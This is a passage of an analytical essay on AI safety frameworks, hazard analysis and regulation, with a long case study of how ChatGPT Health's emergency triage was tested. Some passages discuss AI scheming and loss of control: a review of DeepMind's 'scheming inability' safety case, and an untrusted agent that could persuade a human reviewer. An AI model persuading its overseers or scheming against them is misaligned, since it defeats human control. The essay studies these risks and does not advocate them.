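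OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two such documents. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with a "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with a "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had a risk to control before it had put the model into a product.

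In May 2026 OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over a model. The severe harms in its scope include any single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts most of these risks into tiers by what a model can do. The exception is manipulation, where it expects monitoring after release to work better against influence campaigns than testing beforehand. Here OpenAI partly accepts the case for analysing risk by use, since the harm from a persuasive paragraph may depend on whether somebody sends it to a million voters.

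Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives use a more formal role. The July 2026 version has four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that can do the work of whole research teams. The fourth applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and that would be capable of some sabotage. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies and later in governments. The same model could therefore cross it when used in a ministry but not when used in a homework app.

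Anthropic also made its policy less binding in 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow those recommendations alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

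In GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, outside researchers on AI governance say they prefer honesty about such limits to commitments that a company will not keep. But they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could still pause development whenever it saw fit. In November, it paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's (2026) *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

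METR singles out Nvidia and Cohere for stressing the risks of particular domains instead of concentrating only on catastrophe. Nvidia sorts models by their capabilities, their intended use and how much they do without supervision. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, names harms such as insecure computer code and illegal discrimination.

| Company | Main risks | How use affects the analysis |
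|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misaligned models | The scale and openness of a release affect the residual risk |
| OpenAI | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Monitoring after release is the main answer to manipulation |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | One threshold depends on how far people rely on a system and what it can access |
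| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, large-scale discrimination | Intended use helps to determine the risk category |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination, insecure code | The list includes ordinary harms that a business customer could cause or suffer |

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both state that their frameworks cover only the most severe risks and that other company policies deal with the rest. The frameworks are where the largest developers have published the most about thresholds, tests and who makes the decisions.

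### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each criterion had a checklist and a score from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. Wording such as "may consider" scored lower than a firm promise. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more checked all 780 scores for consistency.

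The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would score 54%. Companies could therefore improve a lot without waiting for new research.

Risk identification is the part closest to hazard analysis, and companies' scores on it ranged from 7% for Cohere, Microsoft and Naver to 32% for OpenAI, with a median of 16%. Most companies monitored two to four types of risk and gave little reason for excluding others. None committed to a process for discovering new types, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. Waymo, by comparison, tracks how often its engineers discover new dangerous situations.

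Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of causes, and no company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. They tended to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Waymo doesn't publish its targets either, but it says it sets them before each review.

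Some of this may have changed. OpenAI reports in its 2026 document that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for three of its four types of risk. Google DeepMind says it continues to look for further types. Both statements go beyond a fixed list, though neither describes a method.

The study also found few independent checks inside the companies. The median score was 0% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. In older industries, people in these roles can object when commercial pressure starts to override safety.

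Stelling and colleagues scored published promises, which may differ from practice. A careful company with a short policy would score badly, while another could score well and then break its promises. xAI, for example, promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a report on them. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, knowing that a young field would fall short of it. They assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company rewrote it. Their own organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

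Cohere came last in the study, although the harms it names are close to those its customers might encounter. The study gives higher scores to frameworks with detailed processes and firm commitments for managing severe risks, and does not measure attention to particular uses. A framework could therefore score much higher than Cohere's without mentioning any setting where AI is used, such as a hospital or a school.

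### The missing hazard analysis

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) examines how the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI describe the search for hazards. It found workshops, exercises with experts, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method. Good experts can think of many dangers in a workshop, but it is hard to tell what they have overlooked without a method that takes them through the system piece by piece. The developers' work may be more thorough than their public documents show.

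Mylius then tried System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the control-based method from the triage example. He applied it to other researchers' published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that a company uses for its own research but does not fully trust. He listed the losses the company would want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, and the commands that people and programs give one another. To keep the demonstration small, he focused on one of the 18 hazards and traced the causes of four unsafe commands.

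He found causes that the sketch had not made explicit, and several had little to do with the model's abilities. In one scenario, staff notice an incident but delay shutting the system down because managers want to finish urgent work and the security team lacks the authority to overrule them, which no capability test would reveal. Other causes included a software bug, a missing check and a human reviewer who gives in to persuasion.

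The trial shows that STPA can add something, but it does not measure how much. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, Mylius chose the four commands as illustrations, and he did not compare STPA with another method on the same case. He accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

Mylius points to a pilot at Google, one of the largest AI companies, that may reassure developers who think STPA takes too long for a fast-moving industry. Two engineers working part-time for five months applied the method to the reliability of a service. They found defects, and catching these at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot did not cover the dangers in Google's frontier framework.

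The trial also depended on a specific setting. Before he could look for unsafe commands, Mylius had to know who used the agent, which files it could reach and who checked its work. He needed these details even though he was studying the kind of severe risk that developers usually assess by capability.

An outside review of a safety case published by Google DeepMind found similar gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) compared the case with the engineering documents that would normally support it. The review took about four person-months. The reviewers considered Google DeepMind's description of three ways harm could come about a useful start, but they found no structured hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings. They also found no argument that the list of hazards was complete, and no sign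 that anyone had used a recognised method to compile it.

The limits of the case were also vague. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors over four months, but did not tie this period to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues wanted the company to say in advance what would make it reopen the case, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a wider deployment. They also wanted it to update the hazard log using reports of odd behaviour and near misses. These limits matter more for AI than for most machines because the developer keeps trying to make the model more capable, and the case may no longer hold once it succeeds.

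The reviewers worked from published material, so the missing documents may exist inside Google DeepMind. They could not tell whether the company had used the case to make a release decision or had written it as research, which would need less support. They praised the company for publishing enough for outsiders to criticise.

These critics are not entirely independent. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI helped conceive the review and co-wrote the scoring study. Bloomfield had already argued, with Rushby, that safety makes sense only in relation to an environment. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate groups would be, although anyone can read the frameworks to check that the commitments are missing.

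### Whether a safety case needs a product

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers and developers have borrowed the term "safety case" from older industries, but not much of the method. Their main complaint is that developers tend to make the safety case for a frontier model after the model is finished, arguing that it is safe to release because tests have not found it doing anything dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one part of its safety case.

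They also question borrowing the term. Researchers recommend safety cases for AI because aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries use them, but the comparison gives no reason to trust an AI safety case if developers do not adopt those industries' methods.

A smaller part of Feakins and colleagues' complaint is about context. They object to a proposal to turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, because they think a safety case should fit a particular system and setting. They also ask when a badly specified goal in a model becomes a hazard. If it counts as a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, the analysis leaves out smaller harms, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

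Their worked example does little to restore the link to a setting. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The example covers weapons and deceptive models but doesn't specify a product or its users. It improves on earlier attempts by including evidence from every stage of a model's life, but it would not help a hospital decide whether to use the model.

Developers have good reasons to analyse some dangers without a product in mind. If someone steals a model's weights, an analysis of the developer's own products would not cover what the thief does with them. A model can also do damage inside the company that trains it, before it has any customers. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include theft and internal use in their frameworks.

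Another reason is the scale of the possible harm. Older industries learned much of what they know from accidents. Despite their criticism, Stelling and colleagues point out that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, so developers might not get the chance to learn from them. A developer that waited to see which products people built would look for the worst dangers too late.

Capability tests are also more practical. Nobody can write a hazard analysis for every task that people might give a general-purpose model, and even an electric motor with a handful of layouts proved difficult to analyse. A developer can test a model once for a few dangerous abilities, and the results are useful for every product that contains it.

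These are strong arguments for testing capabilities, but developers should also search systematically for hazards. Engineers can analyse theft and internal use as methodically as they analyse a train door, and Mylius has begun to do so for internal use. Although the number of possible uses is huge, developers should still analyse the few that they choose, advertise and sell.

### The same division in European law

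The European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes both kinds of analysis and makes different companies mainly responsible for each. The developer of a general-purpose model has extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which depends on its capabilities. The developer must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

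Other duties depend on what a system is for. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes marking students' work, choosing between job applicants and triaging patients in emergency healthcare. AI in some products that already need outside safety checks, such as many medical devices, also counts as high-risk. The company that supplies such a system must manage its risks throughout its life, in its intended use and under foreseeable misuse. An integrator that builds a high-risk product around someone else's model therefore has to do the use-based analysis. The model's developer must give the integrator documentation of what the model can and cannot do.

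Developers can show that they meet the duties for systemic risk by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The part of the code that METR quotes requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers in terms of a model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Signatories may also add other measures, such as how a model tends to behave. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, likewise requires large developers to publish how they assess capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation under the law, according to Stelling and colleagues.

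Signatories to the Code must report to the EU's AI Office how people have used a model and how they expect people to use it. They must also consider factors that affect risk, such as how they release the model, which tools it can access and how many users it has. But they do this to judge systemic risk, and they do not have to work through the ways a triage service or a tutoring app might fail.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to begin that month, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028. In the meantime, makers of medical devices must follow the existing rules for those devices.

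## ChatGPT Health and the tests made before and after its launch

OpenAI develops, integrates and deploys ChatGPT, so it can carry out a whole use-based analysis itself. In January 2026 it chose health as a use to develop and promote. ChatGPT Health began as a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect their medical records, Apple Health and other wellness apps. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) suggests using the product to understand test results, prepare for an appointment or compare insurance plans.

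OpenAI first offered Health to a small group of people from a waitlist, excluding those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. On 23 July it began offering Health to all adult users in the United States. By then, among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations in ChatGPT had happened outside Health, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If the user permits it, ChatGPT can now draw on connected health data in any conversation, including one about where to eat.

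A safety analysis that covered only the original Health space would have missed most of these conversations. The new design also adds hazards. For example, OpenAI warns that a medication may stay on someone's record after they stop taking it, so ChatGPT could base its advice on an outdated list.

### Who uses what

Far more people ask ChatGPT about health than have used ChatGPT Health, and some reports confuse the two groups. In January 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT health questions. *Solidarity or Segregation?*, an article on health disparities, correctly gives this figure for ChatGPT as a whole. Mount Sinai's press release about the first independent test, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), mistakenly gives it for ChatGPT Health, which had a waitlist at the time.

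OpenAI's weekly figures of 230 million people in January and 300 million in July also cover all of ChatGPT. Neither launch announcement gives a number for the Health product. A fault found in ChatGPT Health in January directly affected a small group, though the same fault might have existed in ordinary ChatGPT. A good test result for an ordinary ChatGPT model applies to many more people, but it may not hold once the model can read their medical records.

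### How HealthBench works

OpenAI released HealthBench, its main public test of medical answers, in May 2025, having built it with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries. The test consists of 5,000 conversations across 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, AI generated some of the conversations, and others came from people trying to expose models' weaknesses.

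Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the next reply. Doctors wrote a checklist, or rubric, for each conversation. The checklists contain 48,562 criteria in total, almost ten per conversation. According to TechRound, each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty for misleading the user. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria the reply meets, and the result is a score between 0 and 1.

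Suppose the checklist for someone with chest pain gives 10 points for advising an ambulance, 7 for asking about breathlessness and 5 for using plain language. If the score is the share of available points, a reply that does everything except advise an ambulance earns 12 out of 22, or 0.55. OpenAI's o3, the best model when the benchmark was released, averaged 0.60 across it. Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 0.52, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.32. These averages show that models had improved a lot, but they don't show how often a model missed the most important item on a checklist.

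OpenAI also measured reliability by looking at the worst of a model's answers to the same question instead of the average. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 1 time in 20, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%. This is a sensible test for a product that millions of people use, because each answer may go to a different patient. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's newer models had improved greatly on this measure and that the company acknowledged it had more work to do.

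A model can grade thousands of replies quickly. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with one another. But Girish Nadkarni, who heads AI at Mount Sinai's medical school in New York, warned that this method "may hide errors shared by both model and grader". According to HealthDay, he told STAT News that HealthBench still needed wider human review and separate results for different groups of patients before it could support safety claims.

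OpenAI followed it in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, which covers work that doctors might give a model: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Doctors wrote the conversations, and in about a third of them they were looking for the model's weaknesses. OpenAI also made the hardest conversations 3.5 times as common as they would otherwise have been. Because of both choices, a low score does not mean that a model usually fails at ordinary work.

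The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 alone and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a separate product for medical professionals. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The article cautions that it is unclear how much of the 11-point gain came from the clinical product and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. Still, a product can perform differently from the model inside it, so ChatGPT Health needs its own test results.

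### What OpenAI did before each launch

Before the January launch, OpenAI ran a benchmark and also drew on two years of work with doctors. More than 260 doctors had given feedback on models' answers over 600,000 times, in 30 areas of focus. They helped shape how urgently a model encourages people to see a clinician and how it explains things without oversimplifying. OpenAI also started with a small group of users, which limited how many people an unexpected fault could harm.

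This covers parts of a use-based analysis. The doctors helped find hazards by identifying bad answers, and training on their feedback is a control. But the January announcement contains no hazard analysis, safety case or test results for ChatGPT Health itself. The only test it mentions is HealthBench, which OpenAI used to evaluate the underlying model. The announcement describes the privacy protections in much more detail, including separate storage, extra encryption and security reviews for connected apps.

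OpenAI says doctors "extensively tested" Health with connected medical data before the July launch. The company also had people attack the safeguards that stop ChatGPT from sharing health information inappropriately. The announcement gives no figures from either test, so outsiders cannot tell how many emergencies the doctors tested, what went wrong or what result would have delayed the launch.

OpenAI did release a product-level figure for ChatGPT for Clinicians. Before that launch, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation had one response, about 28 responses did not get that rating. A similar figure for ChatGPT Health would be informative, though patients may be less able than doctors to recognise a wrong dose, since they often ask because they don't know the answer.

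### The first independent test

Two days after the January launch, researchers at Mount Sinai began testing how urgently ChatGPT Health told people to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. The researchers wrote each of 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one with added measurements such as blood tests, for a total of 60 short written cases, or vignettes.

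They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to get. Each of these four details had two options, so every vignette had 16 variants, giving 960 responses. Three doctors on the team had set the correct advice, using published guidelines. They accepted only one level of urgency for half of the vignettes, and either of two neighbouring levels for the other half.

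The results for the vignettes with one correct answer were as follows:

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% |

ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It sent nobody with a minor complaint to an emergency department, but it often advised seeing a doctor when rest at home would have been enough. In 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), it advised care within 24 to 48 hours, which was less urgent care than the patient needed. This error is called under-triage. Some reports gave the wrong figure for it. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy*, for instance, says 48% of emergencies were under-triaged, but that is the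 share ChatGPT Health got right.

The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32. In a separate analysis, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses.

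The headline figure therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers counted. If they had included the textbook cases, it would have been 33 out of 192, or 17%. Without the asthma patient, the original figure would have been 16%. Asking about the same asthma attack 32 times shows that the fault is persistent, but gives little evidence of how common such faults are across other illnesses. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 300 varied cases without a miss to show with 95% confidence that a chatbot under-triages fewer than 1% of emergencies.

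One fault persisted in ChatGPT Health's answers about the asthma patient, who had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one answer, it recognised a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing, then gave too much weight to the patient still being able to speak in full sentences. A hazard log should include this failure even if nobody knows how often it happens, because it suggests a specific test of whether the chatbot responds to signs that a patient is getting worse, as well as to how the patient seems at that moment.

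The comments from friends and relatives had a smaller effect than some summaries suggest. In the cases with two acceptable answers, ChatGPT Health's advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses without a comment and 32 of 240 with one. Thirty of those 32 responses stayed within the range the doctors accepted. The researchers found no significant effect of race or sex, but the tests produced too few failures to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

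### The crisis alerts

The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, an American helpline, when a user described suicidal thoughts. In one case, the patient had thought of a specific method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the patient's feelings and history, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results.

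The banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. It was less reliable when the patient had thought of a method, which usually means greater danger. Responses without a banner could still offer help. In the case with the blood tests, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in every response, which the researchers counted as acceptable.

This may be a more important result than the 52%. ChatGPT Health is meant to bring medical data into a conversation, and here irrelevant medical data made a safeguard disappear. A team doing a hazard study could have asked what happens to the crisis banner when a user attaches normal test results. Testers could not have found the fault by testing only the underlying model, because the banner is part of the product.

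### How the answer format changed the results

Mount Sinai's researchers used a standard prompt for every case, which told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. This made the answers easy to compare, but people don't normally talk to a chatbot like this. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the format had affected the results.

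ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where the researchers work, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google instead. Their first study used 17 new scenarios that AI models had written under a doctor's direction. Five models gave the correct advice in 63.6% of cases when given an exam-style prompt, and in 70.1% when given an ordinary patient's message and allowed to answer freely.

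The difference was much larger for one asthma case. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. For GPT-5.2, the number rose from 4 to 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats, so the effect also depended on the model.

The first study's weakness was that its two main conditions differed in several ways at once. Some of the ordinary messages left out medical measurements, and the models' background instructions differed between the conditions. For the second study, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the basic versions of the 60 original vignettes, without the changes to race, sex and so on. They kept the medical facts the same and varied only the wording and the form of the answer. A doctor checked the rewritten messages, and the team tested six models.

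| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, choice of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, choice of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, more natural conversation made the overall results slightly worse. The second study is better evidence on this point because it used the original cases and changed fewer things at once. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept this, and no longer make the general claim, as they did in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation corrects a model's triage mistakes.

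The free-text answers explain much of the jump from 21% to 50%. For the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis, models typically advised checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a clinician that day, and going to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't test. The original scale has no option between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". The two AI judges that converted the answers into letters often put this same-day advice in the less urgent category, which counted as a failure.

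About 60% of all the free answers depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% contained a direct question. A test that ends after one reply cannot show what the model would do next. But further conversation would not always solve the problem, because Bean's and Hua's teams often saw people leave out necessary facts and models fail to ask for them.

Format also does not explain all the failures. When the asthma patient described only symptoms, most models' answers did not reach the emergency level in any format, and none of the 12 free-form answers to the patient's wording reached it. The models may share a weakness here, or the original researchers may have set too strict a standard. The doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro's team favoured the second explanation and rated 20 of 23 answers safe. But this was one doctor's opinion of a small sample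 weighted towards difficult cases.

### What the two papers can support

The replication's 17% under-triage rate for emergencies comes from other models answering the basic version of each vignette, so it does not establish the rate for ChatGPT Health. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four vignettes, or 25%. Even if the four were a random sample of emergencies, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%.

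Neither paper provides a usable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies among real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues present strong evidence that in January 2026 it handled one asthma case badly and showed the crisis banner inconsistently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not examine the banner, so their criticism largely does not affect that result, but they present strong evidence that the form of a test can change a model's measured failure rate threefold.

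They propose an experiment closer to real use, in which the model may ask questions and receives answers written in advance, so that another AI doesn't have to play the patient. OpenAI could go further because it has the actual product, the doctors and, subject to its privacy rules, real conversations it could use to choose realistic cases.

### OpenAI's response and its June results

According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), OpenAI responded to the Mount Sinai study by saying that people should use Health over several messages, that access was still limited and that it was still improving the product. The replication gives some support to the point about several messages. Limited access was a reasonable defence in March, but it no longer applied once OpenAI opened Health to American adults in July.

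Between those dates, OpenAI replaced the model that most people used. The Mount Sinai team had tested a version of ChatGPT Health that ran on GPT-5-mini. In May, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant, which is available to free users. In June, OpenAI published *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which reports two separate measurements of its progress.

In the first test, doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of doctors compared these with replies from old and new models, reviewing 3,500 responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies higher than those of both the doctors and the older models. GPT-5.5 Instant also missed fewer warning signs and less often failed to ask for information it needed, which are the faults that matter most in triage.

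This is good evidence of improvement because doctors judged the answers. But OpenAI organised the comparison, and in its announcement it said only that GPT-5.5 Instant missed warning signs less often than the alternatives, not how often it missed them. Doctors also seldom work by writing one long reply to a stranger. In a clinic they can examine the patient and ask more questions, so a model that writes better replies than doctors is not necessarily better than an appointment.

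The second measurement comes from software that OpenAI uses to monitor real conversations for possible factual errors. Over two months, the share of health responses with at least one flagged problem fell by 71%, but the announcement doesn't give the starting rate. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 0.1% to 0.029% are both 71% reductions, but the first would leave a hundred times as many flagged responses. OpenAI reports billions of health messages a week, so even a rate of 0.029% could mean hundreds of thousands of flagged responses each week.

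The monitor is also poorly suited to finding the failure in the asthma case. ChatGPT Health correctly noticed the raised carbon dioxide level but wrongly recommended waiting, which was dangerous advice even though the answer contained no factual errors. OpenAI would need to monitor the urgency of ChatGPT Health's recommendations separately, preferably by checking what happened to a sample of patients who consented to follow-up.

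### Later tests and rival products

A later independent test of lung and breathing questions had more encouraging results for current models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared 150 responses from each of three models. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 7 responses, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 and xAI's Grok 4.1 in 20. For high-risk questions, the figures were 4, 8 and 11 out of 50.

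The difference between ChatGPT-5.5's 8% rate on high-risk asthma questions and the 52% rate does not measure how much ChatGPT Health improved, because the researchers used different cases and tested the general model without the Health product. The 8% rate is based on only 50 responses, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The range would be wider if several responses came from the same question.

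Asking a model how sure it is may not help catch the remaining errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they under-triaged.

Several of these tests included models from Anthropic and Google. On HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, close to the 48.1 of GPT-5.4 without the clinical product. OpenAI designed that test and ran the comparison. In the second replication study, which academics in Australia ran, no model clearly led when given the exact original prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 gave acceptable advice in 85.8% of cases, and the other five models did so in 80.8% to 81.7%.

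Both rivals are also selling or developing medical products. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Google had a partnership with b.well, which connects medical records to ChatGPT Health, but had not added a comparable health feature to its Gemini chatbot. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are moving further into medicine and that Google is concentrating on drug development.

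Research on a more specialised system shows why comparing general models is not enough. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) tested an "AI co-clinician" that could see and hear a patient. The system scored 92% on triage, the same as primary care doctors, while OpenAI's GPT-Realtime scored 55%. Without its planner component, the co-clinician scored only 57%, so a test that left the planner out would greatly underestimate the system. The triage score alone would also hide a serious weakness in asking about past illnesses, where the co-clinician scored 39% and the doctors 93%.

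### Why it matters that Health is "not intended for diagnosis"

American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A company's stated purpose for its product can therefore affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, examines it before release. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and that it supports medical care without replacing it.

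OpenAI's description of the product is less clear-cut. In the January announcement, it also says that doctors helped shape how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. Advising people on how urgently they need care is close to triage, even if the chatbot never names a disease. For a person with chest pain, advice to wait two days may matter more than a diagnosis.

The FDA has signalled that it wants to regulate this area lightly. The day before the launch, its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the agency would limit regulation of wearable devices and software that support healthy lifestyles. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health To Connect Medical Records, Wellness Apps* reports that he has also called ChatGPT a product to promote, while urging caution about major safety concerns. These remarks do not settle whether triage advice from a chatbot counts as supporting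 a healthy lifestyle.

Intended use worked better as a dividing line when most products did only one thing, according to a report from a medical journal's summit cited in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026). Generative AI can do so many tasks that a single declared purpose describes it poorly. The paper also says that some makers of mental health chatbots probably avoid FDA review by presenting them as wellness products.

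A hazard analysis has to cover foreseeable uses, including those the disclaimer advises against. Nadkarni, the senior author of the triage study, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that people will realistically use these tools for diagnosis and treatment. He thinks limited access to healthcare creates a real need for them, and he wants safety tests that reveal where they fail so that developers can add safeguards. Nick Tiller, a health researcher in California, expects people to rely on the chatbot more if it has access to their personal records. He called the July launch irresponsible in WTOP News' *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026), though he conceded that the models in his own critical study were out of date.

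Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need checks before release like those for medical devices. At a minimum, they want independent evidence that a product is safe in emergencies before the public can use it widely. This requirement would fill a gap, but the FDA's existing process would not necessarily provide that evidence. Tobey and colleagues point out that the FDA can clear a device without proof that it improves patients' health. They also cite a study of about 1,000 AI medical devices, which found that most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not been clinically tested.

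When a chatbot is released without prior review, patients who believe it harmed them can sue. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice when it opened Health to American adults.

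## Chatbots used for emotional support and by teenagers

OpenAI planned ChatGPT Health as a product and consulted doctors before launching it. OpenAI had no such plan for emotional support, but people began telling ChatGPT about loneliness, breakups and suicidal thoughts. In October 2025, almost three years after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI first published estimates of how many users showed signs of a crisis.

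By then the use was widespread. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says OpenAI engineers told him that autumn that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users relied on it for mental health support. That would be 40 to 80 million people. WUSF's *Your new therapist* (2026) reports this second-hand figure and a poll by KFF, a health research organisation, in which about 3 in 10 respondents aged 18 to 29 had turned to a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year. Nearly 60% of the adults who used a chatbot for this did not follow up with a professional. The US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* reports that nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025.

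### Intended and actual use

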